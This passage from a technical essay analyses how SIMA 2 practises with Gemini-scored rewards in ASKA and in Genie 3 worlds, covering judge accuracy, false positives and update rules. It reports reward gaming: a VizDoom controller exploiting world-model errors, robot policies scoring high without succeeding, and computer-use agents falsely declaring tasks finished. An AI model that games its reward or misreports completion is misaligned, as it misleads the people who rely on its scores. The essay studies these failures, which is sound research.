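Newer models still become less accurate when the setting changes. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested several of them on four still frames from each robot attempt. GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy was 93.3% on one type of low-cost arm but 77.8% on a mixture of other robots and laboratories. Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 91.9% to 73.9%. A developer who tests a judge in one game therefore can't assume it will be as accurate in the next.

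The same score can also mean different things in different settings. Chen trained a judge, RoboJev, to estimate the probability of success. Its estimates differed from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average on the familiar arm, but by about 15 on the unfamiliar robots. Similarly, SIMA 2's threshold of 50 may separate successes from failures in Valheim but be too low or too high in ASKA.

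Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents. The most common error was to accept a run in which the agent wrongly declared the task finished. On 284 hard cases, the best model was right less than 70% of the time and the average was 52%, close to chance. The models relied more on the agent's own account than on the screen.

SIMA 2 also writes text, such as "I found a campfire". The report describes the reward model as scoring video but does not specify whether the model also receives this text. A developer building a similar system should leave the agent's claims out of the reward model's input.

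In *BrowserArena* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of web agents. It agreed with people 48% of the time when it had only screen recordings and 79% when it had only the written record of each run. The test covered just 25 comparisons and used an old model, but giving the judge a record of key presses alongside the video seems worth trying.

Some judges are strict. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 real robot videos under a prompt that told it to count a success only if the robot had fully completed the task. It rejected 90% of the failures but also missed about a third of the successes. The large language models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* were strict too, and found only 35–65% of the successful runs. Leniency seems to depend on the model, the prompt and the material being judged, so a developer has to measure how often their own judge accepts failures and how often it rejects successes.

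### Why new skills get the worst labels

When successes are rare, most of the attempts that the reward model passes can be failures, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this. The table shows how 1,000 attempts at a task would be scored as the agent improves, if the reward model passed 90% of real successes and 10% of failures. These rates are invented, and are better than most of the measured ones above.

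| True success rate | Successes passed | Failures passed | Passed attempts that are real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 60% | 540 | 40 | 93% |

At a 5% success rate, 950 attempts fail, and the 10% of them wrongly labelled as successes (95) outnumber the 50 real successes. About two thirds of the attempts labelled as successes are therefore failures, even though the reward model is the same in every row. The training data is worst for the newest skills, where the agent most needs good examples.

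Let $p$ be the true success rate, $r$ the share of successes that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of failures that it passes. Among the attempts that pass, the ratio of real to false successes is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r}{f}.$$

The second factor, which describes the judge, is 9 in the example. At a 5% success rate, the first factor is 1/19, so there are 9 real successes for every 19 false ones.

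Published precision, the share of passed attempts that actually succeeded, therefore does not carry over to a new task. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, a small model called Kev-4B had 65% precision on a set of runs of which 32% succeeded. With the same two error rates and a 5% success rate, its precision would be about 17%.

One way to improve the ratio is to choose tasks that the agent already completes fairly often. If the agent succeeds half the time, 90% of the passed attempts in the example are real successes. DeepMind tells the task setter to prefer achievable tasks, which therefore helps with labelling as well as learning.

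The other is to raise the threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold passes 70% of successes and 2% of failures. At a 5% success rate, 35 real successes and 19 false ones pass out of 1,000 attempts, so 65% of those that pass are real instead of 32%. However, 10 of the 45 real successes that passed before no longer do.

*VLAW* (2026), a project on training robot policies, found that a model gave too many false positives when asked for a plain yes or no. The project instead required the model's probability for "yes" to exceed 0.8, which cut the false positives substantially.

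Moving the threshold reduces either false positives or missed successes but increases the other. A better judge misses fewer successes at the same false-positive rate. *SeekJudge* (2026) compared judges of computer-use agents at equal false-positive rates. On *AgentRewardBench*, its scoring model found 70% of the successes, while an older judge found 54%. A developer with a few hundred labelled attempts from the game can compare two rubric prompts the same way.

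### Are false positives worse than missed successes?

Raising the threshold makes sense only if a false success does more harm than a missed one. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with the older image–text similarity rewards in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Crafter, and a navigation task in a simple grid world.

They first tested the similarity scores by altering matching pairs of recordings and instructions. They reversed the recording, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped the order of two steps or cut one step out. The recording no longer fulfilled the instruction, but the scores often stayed high. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents also received rewards for falling off cliffs.

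Agents trained with these rewards scored lower in all three settings than agents trained without any extra reward, and even further below agents rewarded for seeking out novelty. Huang and colleagues also note that ELLM, the system in which Codex suggested goals for an agent in Crafter, used a simplified version of the game and had access to its internal state. They found that ELLM did no better than novelty-seeking alone in the original game.

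To separate the two kinds of error, they built an artificial reward from correct information and deliberately introduced errors into it. One version left out some of the rewards the agent had earned. The other kept them all but added a small reward of 0.1 at places where the agent had achieved nothing. The false rewards reduced the agent's final score more than the missing ones did.

To address this, they gave a reward only once, and only when the similarity exceeded a high threshold. This alone improved scores by 36.5% on average. They then also reduced the reward for any instruction that the model marked as fulfilled suspiciously often, which helped in Montezuma's Revenge and the grid world but made results worse in Crafter.

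This may apply less to SIMA 2. Gemini scores a whole video against a rubric, so it should be much less prone to confusing "do" with "do not". Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks may exaggerate the harm of false positives, because they involve long sequences and rare rewards.

The harm from a scoring error also depends on the training method. If training uses no baseline, scoring a success as a failure only wastes the attempt, while scoring a failure as a success teaches the agent to repeat the failure. With a baseline, a missed success also pushes the agent away from something it did right. False positives are still the greater worry when successes are rare, because there are many more failures to misjudge. An agent trained on the scores may also learn to produce more false positives.

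### What a video can hide

Even a perfect judge would make some errors, because a recording doesn't always show whether the attempt succeeded. The person who labelled Chen's 200 robot videos from public collections could not tell from 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded.

In a game, the decisive event may happen off screen. An agent told to lead a villager to the shelter may walk in front, with the villager behind the camera. An agent told to close a gate may turn away before the gate shuts. Such cases would be easier to judge if the recording ran a few seconds longer or the agent looked at the result before stopping. Looking back would conflict with directedness, however, if the rubric treats it as an unnecessary action.

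Inventory changes can also be hard to judge from video. When an agent picks up a stone, the stone may vanish from the ground, but crafting an axe may change only a list in a closed menu. A developer can open the inventory at the start and end of each attempt and include both views in the video. The judge needs both because the agent may have had the axe from the start.

Many games announce an event with a message that soon disappears, and a judge that receives only some of the frames can miss it. If the judge receives ten evenly spaced frames from a one-minute attempt, including the first and last, the frames are about 6.7 seconds apart, and a two-second message has only about a 30% chance of appearing in one. At one frame per second, the rate in *PlaySuite*, the message would appear in at least one frame. The SIMA 2 report does not specify the rate for its reward model. For a task with a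 known message, a text detector that runs on every frame takes little compute and is more dependable.

Finally, the right outcome may occur without the agent causing it. One of DeepMind's fixed tasks in ASKA is "Extinguish the campfire". If the fire burned out on its own while the agent stood nearby, the final picture would look like a success. The same would be true if a villager killed a wolf or a menu was already open.

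Chen and colleagues guarded against such cases in *SWE-Game* by running the game a second time with no input. If the game reached the goal anyway, the original run earned no credit. In ASKA, a developer could load a saved game and let the character stand still for as long as the attempt lasted. One idle run is not conclusive, because weather and villagers may behave differently each time, but a task that is often completed without the agent's help is a poor one to practise.

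## Training on the scored attempts, and the results in ASKA

Each scored attempt goes into the store of self-generated experience, and DeepMind trains the next generation of the agent on this data. According to the *SIMA 2* announcement, this lets the agent improve at tasks it previously failed, without human demonstrations or intervention.

The *SIMA 2* report does not name the update rule, the formula that turns scored attempts into changes in the network's weights. This rule determines what the agent can learn from its failures. DeepMind used reinforcement learning earlier, in the ten training environments, but that stage relied on coded checks and excluded ASKA, so the practice cycle may use a different rule. The report also does not specify whether each generation starts from the previous one's weights or from the original SIMA 2, or whether attempts by older generations stay in the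 store.

### Three candidate rules

Three common rules fit the report's description. All of them change the weights $\theta$ in a direction of the form

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i w_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid l_i, h_{i,t}),$$

where $i$ runs over the stored attempts and $t$ over the steps in each attempt. This is the textbook reinforcement-learning formula given earlier, the *policy gradient*, with a weight $w_i$ in place of the reward. The rules differ in how they get $w_i$ from the rubric score $S_i$:

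- Imitation of successes: $w_i = 1$ if $S_i \ge 50$, and 0 otherwise.
- Score-weighted imitation: $w_i = S_i/100$.
- Policy gradient with a baseline: $w_i = (S_i - b)/100$, where $b$ is the average score on that task.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at "Gather the berries", with an average score of 45.

| Score | Imitation of successes | Score-weighted imitation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
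| 80 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.35 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.15 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.35 |

Because the reward model gives one score for the whole video, every action in an attempt gets the same weight. If the agent walks into a wall for ten seconds and then gathers the berries, training reinforces both. The useful actions stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the high-scoring ones.

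**Imitation of successes** is the simplest rule to run. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a paper on steering robot policies, used it as a comparison method. It let a robot policy attempt a task 30 times, then trained the policy on the successful attempts with its original imitation loss. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, classifies this as supervised learning even though the policy collected the data itself.

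Under this rule, the agent learns nothing from failures. The rule also treats a score of 51 like a score of 100, so the rubric's finer judgements about directedness don't affect training. A developer could raise the threshold, but that leaves fewer examples. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which trained agents on recorded games of StarCraft II, found that training only on the best games hurt generalisation. Training on all the games first and then fine-tuning on the best ones worked better than using either set alone.

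Copying only successes can also leave an agent unable to recover from a mistake. *Failing Forward* (2026) argues that robot policies trained this way often cannot recover from unexpected states, because their training never covered corrections. Some successful attempts do include a recovery, such as when the agent takes a wrong turn, notices and comes back. A strict threshold would tend to remove those attempts, since the detour lowers their score for directedness.

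**Score-weighted imitation** uses the whole range of scores, but it still copies failures, though more weakly. If the store holds ten attempts that scored 20 and one that scored 90, the ten bad attempts have a total weight of 2.0 and the good one has 0.9. A steeper formula such as $w_i = e^{S_i/10}$ fixes this by making the good attempt outweigh the ten bad ones by about 110 to 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes another version that weights each action by its *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than expected.

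**Policy gradients** can train an agent on its failures by giving below-average attempts a negative weight, which makes the agent less likely to repeat them. A failure gives weaker guidance than a success because the agent learns that one key press was wrong, but not which of the other 95 keys was right.

Negative weights can also ruin a policy when it trains on stored attempts. Lowering an action's probability from 10% to 1% reduces its logarithm by 2.3, and so does lowering it from 1% to 0.1%. The training objective therefore improves by the same amount with each tenfold reduction, however unlikely the action has already become. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on training language models, describes catastrophic failures caused by this. Dropping the failed attempts removes the danger, since no probability can rise above 100%, but it also keeps the policy close to the one that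 collected the data. The agent then has to collect new attempts more often to keep improving.

Practical policy-gradient methods limit the damage in other ways. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once it has moved a set distance from its value when the agent collected the data. *Physical AI* reports that, for a robot policy called OpenVLA, reinforcement learning, and PPO in particular, generalised better than supervised fine-tuning when the meaning of the task or the conditions of execution changed, and about as well when only the visuals changed. The survey also warns that reward-based training can erode what a model learned in pretraining.

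The difference between the rules matters most on a hard task. Suppose four attempts all fail, with scores of 5, 10, 20 and 45. Imitation of successes would have no examples to train on. A policy gradient subtracts the average of 20 from each score and pushes the agent towards the attempt that scored 45. This helps if the agent reached the berry bush in that attempt and ran out of time, but does harm if it got most of its points for walking purposefully in the wrong direction.

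### Rewarding progress at every step

A related robotics paper, *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025), does name its training rule. In that project, robots practised pushing objects around a table, using rewards from their own foundation model. The *SIMA 2* report cites this work as an earlier use of a foundation model to estimate task completion. Both projects were done at Google DeepMind, but that does not show that SIMA 2 uses the same rule.

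The researchers first trained a model on human demonstrations to do two things: choose actions, and predict how many steps remained until the robot reached its goal. If $d(o_t, g)$ is the predicted number of steps from the camera view $o_t$ to the goal $g$, the reward for a step is the drop in that number:

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g).$$

If the prediction falls from 20 steps to 18, the reward is 2. If the robot then knocks the object away and the prediction rises to 25, the reward is −7. For each action, the researchers added up the rewards from that point on, counting later ones less:

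$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i, \qquad \gamma = 0.9.$$

They then used $R_t$ as the weight on that action. This is REINFORCE, the simple policy gradient described at the start, with a separate weight for each action instead of one for the whole attempt. The robot can therefore learn from a failed attempt that its first ten moves were good and the eleventh was a mistake. SIMA 2 gives each video a single score, which cannot distinguish the good moves from the bad ones.

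Ghasemipour and colleagues avoided training on stale data by emptying their store after every 16 updates and collecting new attempts with the latest policy. They also computed the rewards with a frozen copy of the model, so training the policy could not change how attempts were scored.

On real robots, practice raised the success rate from about 62% to about 87%. It took about 20 hours on three or four robots, while one person watched them all and put back blocks that fell off the table. The number of practice attempts was only about 3% of the number of human demonstrations available for that type of task.

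The researchers then replaced the blocks with a banana, which had not appeared in the demonstrations. Bananas spin when pushed in the wrong place. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from 63% to 85%, and the robots had learned to push the banana at its middle or tips. This is the closest parallel to SIMA 2's practice in ASKA, although the robots started with a much higher success rate than SIMA 2 seems to have had.

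The researchers also found that a grader built on a model pretrained jointly on images and text produced much better policies than one whose vision and language parts had been pretrained separately. This supports DeepMind's choice of a broadly trained model like Gemini as the grader. With continued training, however, the success rate could peak and then fall, which the researchers suspect comes from over-optimising the reward. This is a reason to keep older generations, since the latest one may not be the best.

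### Why the agent needs some skill to start with

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

An agent with a 2% success rate has a $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but only about a 45% chance in 30. If the success rate is 0%, more attempts don't help, because none of them will be worth copying.

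Practising a task the agent cannot complete is harmful when the reward model is imperfect, because every attempt scored as a success is a false positive that imitation will train the agent to repeat.

SIMA 2 already had some skill when it started in ASKA, because it had practised gathering, building and using menus in other games. The first agent's average score was below 50 on most of DeepMind's fixed tasks, but an agent with a low average can still succeed occasionally. For example, four attempts that score 5 and one that scores 80 average 20, and the one that scores 80 is a usable training example.

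Breaking a task into steps is one way to raise a success rate that is near zero. Suppose a task has three steps and the agent succeeds at each 20% of the time. It then completes the whole task in 0.8% of attempts, so 100 attempts have only a 55% chance of producing at least one success. If the agent practises each step separately, 100 attempts at a step produce about 20 successes. SIMA 2's task setter can set each step as a separate task.

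In *AdaRSI*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used this approach with robots in a simulated kitchen. A coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol split each task into steps and found the ones that a robot policy could not do reliably, even with different instructions and starting positions. It then attempted those steps repeatedly, sometimes with a program it had written to perform the motion, and kept the successful attempts (755 of 4,457) for training. On a task that involved sorting bottles for recycling, the original policy failed in all 50 test scenes, while the final system succeeded in 54% of them. Two other tasks stayed at 0% in every version of the system tested.

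Failures are also more useful to a system that can work out why they happened. In *VISTA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent revise a robot's *harness*, the code and instructions through which its models control it, without changing the models' weights. On one task, moving a carton onto a rack, the robot at first never succeeded. The agent studied the failures and added a check that the robot had lifted the carton, a second try at the grasp, and a routine for letting go. Success rose to 56%. The remaining failures showed that the check measured the lift from the wrong position. After the agent corrected this and adjusted the release, the robot succeeded every time.

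A new harness replaced the old one only if it succeeded more often in fresh episodes, according to the simulator's check. Across 80 tasks in the LIBERO-Pro benchmark, average success rose from 17.5% to 95.0%. These results are all from simulation. Zhang and colleagues also selected a harness for each task separately, so the 95% does not describe a single agent facing new tasks. Still, the carton task shows that a system can improve from zero successes if it can learn in some way other than copying. SIMA 2's skills are in its network weights, so no one can fix them by correcting a single faulty line. However, a developer could have a model study the failed videos and use its diagnosis to choose the next practice tasks.

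### Practice on a fixed list of tasks

DeepMind's first experiment in ASKA left out the task setter, so that any improvement would come from the scoring and training alone. The agent practised a fixed list of tasks written by people, which included gathering ("Pick up the sticks"), using objects ("Go to sleep in the shelter"), finding a place ("Go closer to the rain collector") and using a menu ("View the tasks of the farm crop").

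For comparison, DeepMind recorded people doing the same tasks, all of whom had played ASKA for at least several hours. The Gemini reward model scored both their recordings and the agent's.

The first agent passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks, where passing meant scoring above 50. Scores rose over successive generations until the agent passed every task and its average score exceeded that of the experienced players. DeepMind also reports that the agent learned to put out a campfire and to find the rain collector and the workshop hut, which it had not known before.

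This experiment's weakness is that the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores. If the model wrongly gives high scores to some behaviour, training will encourage that behaviour and the scores will rise even if the agent plays no better. This has happened with similar graders. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), robot policies trained on rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini models often earned high predicted progress but hardly ever succeeded. The described changes in behaviour suggest that SIMA 2's improvement was at least partly real, but they don't show how much of the rise in scores came from better play.

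DeepMind could also measure performance in ASKA with its coded checks for commercial games. The report uses these checks to compare SIMA 1 with the initial SIMA 2, but gives no such results for the agent after practice.

An agent can also pass a task on average without passing it every time. An average of 55 could come from ten attempts that each scored 55, or from five that scored 90 and five that scored 20, in which case the agent still fails half the time.

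The comparison with experienced players needs similar care, because the rubric rewards acting directly as well as completing the task. Suppose a player always completes the task but looks around first, and scores 75 each time. An agent that scores 100 in four attempts out of five and 20 in the fifth averages 84, which is higher than the player's score even though the agent fails a fifth of its attempts. Experienced players may have no reason to avoid the extra movements that lower their scores, whereas training pushes the agent to avoid them.

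### Why the newcomers' 32% is a different measure

The report contains a second, separate human result for ASKA. As it did for Minecraft, DeepMind measured the first attempts of gamers who were new to the game and had only written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. They succeeded about 32% of the time on 25 tasks.

That figure is a success rate, the share of attempts that passed a coded check, so it cannot be compared with the practice experiment's results, which are average rubric scores from Gemini. An average score of 32 could correspond to almost any success rate below a half. The 25 tasks came from DeepMind's general evaluation suite, and the report does not indicate how many of them, if any, were also on the practice list.

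The newcomers also had no practice, whereas the improved agent had trained for several generations on the tasks used to score it. DeepMind used only people's first attempts because after two or three tasks they had learned the game's mechanics and layout and were no longer newcomers. A fairer comparison would give people and the agent the same tasks, let both practise, and judge both with the same coded checks. People would probably need far fewer attempts than the agent, though the report does not give the agent's total.

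The 32% is a more useful reference for SIMA 2 before it practised, when the agent was also new to the game. Even that comparison needs caution, according to the report, because people more often failed by running out of time, while the agent failed by exploring badly.

### From a new game to a shelter

The second experiment used the full cycle, including the task setter. DeepMind then tested the improved agent by having a person instruct it through ASKA's *technology tree*, the order in which players can make things. A player has to gather certain materials and craft certain tools before building anything large.

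Starting from a new game, the agent got much further than either SIMA 1 or the initial SIMA 2, and built a shelter within the one-hour limit. It had seen no human demonstrations of ASKA, although it had learned from many demonstrations of other games.

Building the shelter is better evidence than the scores on the fixed list, because it does not depend on the reward model's scoring. The game only lets a player build a shelter once they have the materials and have used the right menus. An agent that had only learned to get high scores from the reward model would have got stuck.

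A long chain of tasks is also a demanding test of reliability. Suppose the shelter takes ten steps and the agent gets one try at each. It would finish in about 3% of games if it succeeded at each step 70% of the time, and in about 60% if it succeeded 95% of the time. In the real test the agent had an hour and could presumably retry after a failure, which would narrow the gap. But if it completely lacked a skill that one step required, it still couldn't complete the steps after it. Using the crafting menu may well have been such a skill for the initial agent.

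In this test, the person giving the instructions decided what to do next, so the result shows that the agent could carry out the steps, not that it could plan them. If that person knew which agent was playing, they might have unintentionally given the improved one clearer instructions. The report's text does not give the number of runs. If DeepMind ran the test once per agent, luck could explain part of the difference, since a new game may place the materials nearby or far away.

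### Which part of the practice helped?

Neither ASKA experiment separates the effect of the scores from the effect of extra experience in the game. Training on any recordings of ASKA, good or bad, might help the agent recognise the game's objects and menus. A developer could test this by training a second agent on the same number of attempts, chosen at random from the store. If the agent trained on high-scoring attempts did no better than the second agent, the reward model would be adding little.

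Wang and colleagues did run comparisons of this kind for *AdaRSI*, and the results show why an average can mislead. On 16 multi-step kitchen tasks absent from the robot policy's training, the policy alone succeeded 4.6% of the time. Better code around the policy raised this to 9.9%, and a further round that added training on self-collected attempts raised it to 13.3%. The researchers measured success with the benchmark's own check, in scenes they had set aside for testing.

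The gain from 9.9% to 13.3% came entirely from the bottle-sorting task, because gains and losses on the other 15 tasks cancelled out. Even on bottle-sorting, about half of the improvement came from a revised procedure. With that procedure, the robot succeeded in 14 of 50 scenes using the old weights and in 27 using the new ones. The benefit was broader on a second benchmark, LIBERO-Pro 2.0, where the same round raised success from 39.1% to 49.1%. DeepMind's report plots the score for each ASKA task as well as the average, so readers can see whether a single task produced the average gain.

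*AdaRSI* also has a safeguard that could be useful in a loop like SIMA 2's. The system trains a temporary copy of the policy on each batch of self-collected attempts, and adds the batch to the final training data only if the copy does better at the step in question. Because this test measures whether training on the batch helps, rather than scoring attempts one at a time as a reward model does, it can catch a batch of convincing false successes, provided that the improvement is not measured with the same reward model.

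Such a test needs many attempts to be reliable. Suppose a batch has no effect, the policy succeeds half the time, and the developer compares 20 attempts by the copy with 20 by the original. If the attempts are independent, the copy will come out ahead by luck about 44% of the time, and the developer will accept a useless batch. Requiring the copy to win by a set margin in success rate lowers that figure, and running more attempts with the same margin lowers it further.

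New training can also damage old skills. On a fruit-washing task, the robot's success rate fell from 48% to 32% after the round that added training. Wang and colleagues limited this risk by keeping the original policy and using the newly trained one only for the steps that needed it. DeepMind's report gives no results for the ASKA-trained agent in Valheim, No Man's Sky or the other games that SIMA 2 had already learned, so it is unclear whether practising in ASKA made the agent worse at them.

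## Practice in worlds generated by Genie 3

Practice in a commercial game is limited to what its designers put into it. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, is meant to remove that limit. It is a *world model*, a network that generates the next view of a world from the past views and the player's action. A user describes a place in text or supplies a first image, and a person or an agent can then move around the generated world with a keyboard and mouse.

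### How Genie 3 makes a world

A conventional game engine stores a list of objects and their positions and computes the picture from that list. Genie 3 has no such list. As Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3*, the model creates each frame from the world description, the frames it has already generated and the user's actions. In notation,

$$x_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(x \mid c,\, x_{\le t},\, a_{\le t}),$$

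where $c$ is the description, $x_{\le t}$ the frames so far, $a_{\le t}$ the actions so far and $\phi$ the network's weights. The symbol $\sim$ means that the frame is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same actions need not always lead to the same view.

The agent's instruction $l$ does not appear in this formula. When SIMA 2 presses the key for walking forward, Genie 3 receives the key press but not the instruction, as an ordinary game would. A simulator that did receive the instruction "find a lollipop" might draw one without the agent having to search for it.

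Genie 3 produces 24 frames per second, and its visual memory lasts about a minute. A session lasts a few minutes. Small errors tend to accumulate because each frame builds on earlier ones. An agent can perform only a narrow range of actions directly. Users can change the weather or add a character by typing, but the agent doesn't necessarily make these changes itself. Genie 3 also has trouble simulating interactions between several characters, and text in its worlds is often legible only if the world's description included it.

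These limits exclude much of what SIMA 2 practised in ASKA, where building the shelter took up to an hour and the crafting menu is full of text. They also rule out most coded checks, since a generated world has no stored game state and few reliable on-screen messages.

### From city streets to forests

SIMA 2 could navigate in Genie 3 worlds before practising there. To test whether it could improve, DeepMind had it practise in photorealistic urban worlds and kept photorealistic natural ones for testing. Most tasks in both groups involved navigation. One training task was to find a lollipop in a candy store, and one test task was to reach a red mushroom.

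As in ASKA, DeepMind trained the agent on attempts that Gemini had scored. The *SIMA 2* report mentions a set of training tasks but does not say that the task setter proposed them. The experiment may therefore be closer to ASKA's fixed-list experiment than to the full cycle.

With practice, the agent's scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. In the natural worlds, the practised agent outscored the initial one on most tasks. The SIMA 2 report calls this a preliminary example.

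A gain of 25 points can still leave a score below the success threshold of 50, as when it rises from 10 to 35. The test result is also hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between attempts. If there were ten test tasks and practice had no effect, at least six scores would still rise by chance about 38% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the urban and natural worlds differ in scenery but share a simulator and a judge. Whatever the agent learns about Genie 3 itself will help it as much in the natural worlds as in the urban ones. Some of this knowledge is harmless, such as how far one mouse movement turns the camera. But if the agent learns to exploit Genie 3's mistakes, its scores in the natural worlds will rise too. A developer could look for this by testing the agent before and after practice on navigation tasks in a conventional game such as Valheim, using code to check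 whether it succeeded. The report gives no such result.

### Clune's case for generating any environment

The *SIMA 2* report presents the experiment as a step towards an idea from *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019). Jeff Clune, a computer scientist and member of the SIMA 2 team, argued that the fastest route to general AI may be an algorithm that learns as much as possible by itself. Such an algorithm would have to generate its own training environments, which he considered the hardest and least studied part of the approach.

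Clune wanted to get beyond the limits of POET, an earlier system he helped to develop. POET generated obstacle courses for simulated walking robots by changing the numbers that set the hills, gaps and tree stumps. It kept a new course only if it was neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots. It also moved robots between courses, and a robot moved from another course often did better than one that had stopped improving. But the numbers could only describe obstacle courses, so POET could never generate a door, a lake or a game of chess, however long it ran.

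Clune therefore proposed an encoding that could express every possible environment. He called such an encoding *Darwin Complete*, by analogy with Turing-complete computers, which can in principle run any program. His candidate was a neural network that generates the environment. Recurrent neural networks are Turing complete, so with the right weights such a network could in theory produce anything from a set of labelled images to a 3D world with sound, touch and opponents.

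This argument shows that suitable weights exist, but not that anyone can find them. Clune warned that the range of possible environments may be too large to search, and suggested that researchers might restrict it to worlds with our physics. He also noted that nobody knew what to reward the generator for. His best suggestion was to reward it for environments where agents with experience of earlier ones learn faster than beginners but still have something to learn.

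The generated worlds also have to stay relevant to ours. Clune and his colleagues had trained one network to generate images that would teach another to recognise handwritten digits. The second network learned four times faster from these images than from real digits, although people could not recognise the images as digits. The researchers knew the images worked because they could test the second network on real digits.

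The *SIMA 2* report overstates what Genie 3 can do when it says the Genie models have achieved Clune's goal of a universal world model. Genie 3 generates a huge variety of scenery, and because it learned from real video and games, its worlds resemble places that people care about. But an agent can do little in them except move around, and they last only a few minutes, which is too short for a harvest or a long game of chess.

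The experiment also omitted the open-ended part of Clune's proposal. DeepMind divided an existing set of worlds, and the report describes no process for generating new ones in response to the agent's progress. The experiment does provide early evidence that an agent can learn inside a general-purpose world generator, which the proposal depends on.

### Agents that exploit the simulator's mistakes

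In a generated world, the probability of a trajectory depends on both the policy and the simulator. Leaving aside how the world starts, it is

$$P(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid l, h_t)\; p_\phi(x_{t+1} \mid c, x_{\le t}, a_{\le t}).$$

Training changes only the policy $\pi_\theta$, but the policy can earn higher scores by choosing actions that lead to favourable errors in the simulator $p_\phi$.

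*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early example of practice in a generated world. The task came from VizDoom, a research version of the shooter game Doom, and the agent had to dodge fireballs that monsters threw across a room. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play, then trained a network to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this network's predictions. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

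In early experiments, the controller found a trick that doesn't exist in the actual game. It could move in a way that sometimes kept the monsters from firing at all, and when a fireball started to form, it could move to make the fireball disappear.

Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust the randomness of the predictions with a setting called temperature. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller in the actual game.

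| Temperature | Average score in the generated game | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

In the actual game, the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures did no better than random play, which scored 210, despite their nearly perfect scores in the generated game. At 0.10, the monsters in the generated game never fired, whatever the controller did, so it needed no trick to survive. Higher temperatures made the generated game harder and its mistakes more difficult to exploit. The controller trained at 1.15 scored higher in the actual game than in the generated one.

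The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), attributes such failures mainly to the world model's wrong predictions in situations missing from its training data. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber recommend repeating four steps: let the trained agent play the actual game, add the new recordings to the data, retrain the world model, and retrain the agent.

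SIMA 2 is less exposed to this problem in some ways. It receives only the picture, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber's controller received the world model's internal state as an input, which they compare to having access to a game engine's memory. Their world model also determined when the agent died, and therefore its score, while SIMA 2's scores come from a separate model.

SIMA 2's situation is worse in another way. Ha and Schmidhuber discovered the failures by running each controller in the actual game. A candy store invented by Genie 3 has no original, so nobody can fill in the last column of the table for it or collect recordings of the original to correct Genie 3.

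### A lollipop that appears because the agent looks for it

If SIMA 2 is asked to find a lollipop in a candy store, it might start at the door, from which the far shelf looks like a blur of colours. In a conventional game, the shelf's contents would already be fixed, but in Genie 3 they may still be undetermined. Genie 3 has to fill in the details as the agent walks closer. Lollipops are a likely choice for a colourful shelf in a candy store, so walking towards the shelf can itself cause a lollipop to appear.

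This can still happen when Genie 3 doesn't receive the agent's instruction, because the world description already mentions a candy store and might mention lollipops too.

A small encoding error can have the same effect. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) divides a generative world model's work into three stages: encoding a view as a compact code, predicting the next code, and decoding that code into a picture. Later stages can amplify an early error. If the encoder produces a lollipop-like code for a round red price tag, the decoder may draw a sharp image of a lollipop a few frames later.

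The video would show the agent walking straight to the shelf and stopping in front of a lollipop. A reward model that scores completion and directedness should give this a high score, perhaps 95, which would be fair for the video. But training on many such attempts could teach the agent to walk towards any colourful blur, which in a conventional game might turn out to be a jar of buttons.

An object that Genie 3 invents is a problem when the agent's success depends on something that would not happen in a world with fixed contents. If the agent turns a corner into an aisle it has not yet seen and finds a lollipop there, the invention is harmless, because the agent has searched as a sensible shopper would.

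Suppose the agent has seen up close that the shelf holds only chocolate. If it turns away for more than a minute, the limit of Genie 3's visual memory, Genie 3 may generate different contents when the agent turns back. The agent could then find a lollipop without going anywhere.

To illustrate how much this could help with invented numbers, suppose the agent stands in the middle of the shop, where it has four views, and each newly generated view has a 5% chance of containing a lollipop. In a fixed shop, the agent has about a 19% chance of seeing one when it turns around once ($1 - 0.95^4$), and turning again adds nothing. If Genie 3 does not retain the views and regenerates all four between turns, three turns give the agent twelve chances, and the probability of seeing a lollipop rises to about 46% ($1 - 0.95^{12}$).

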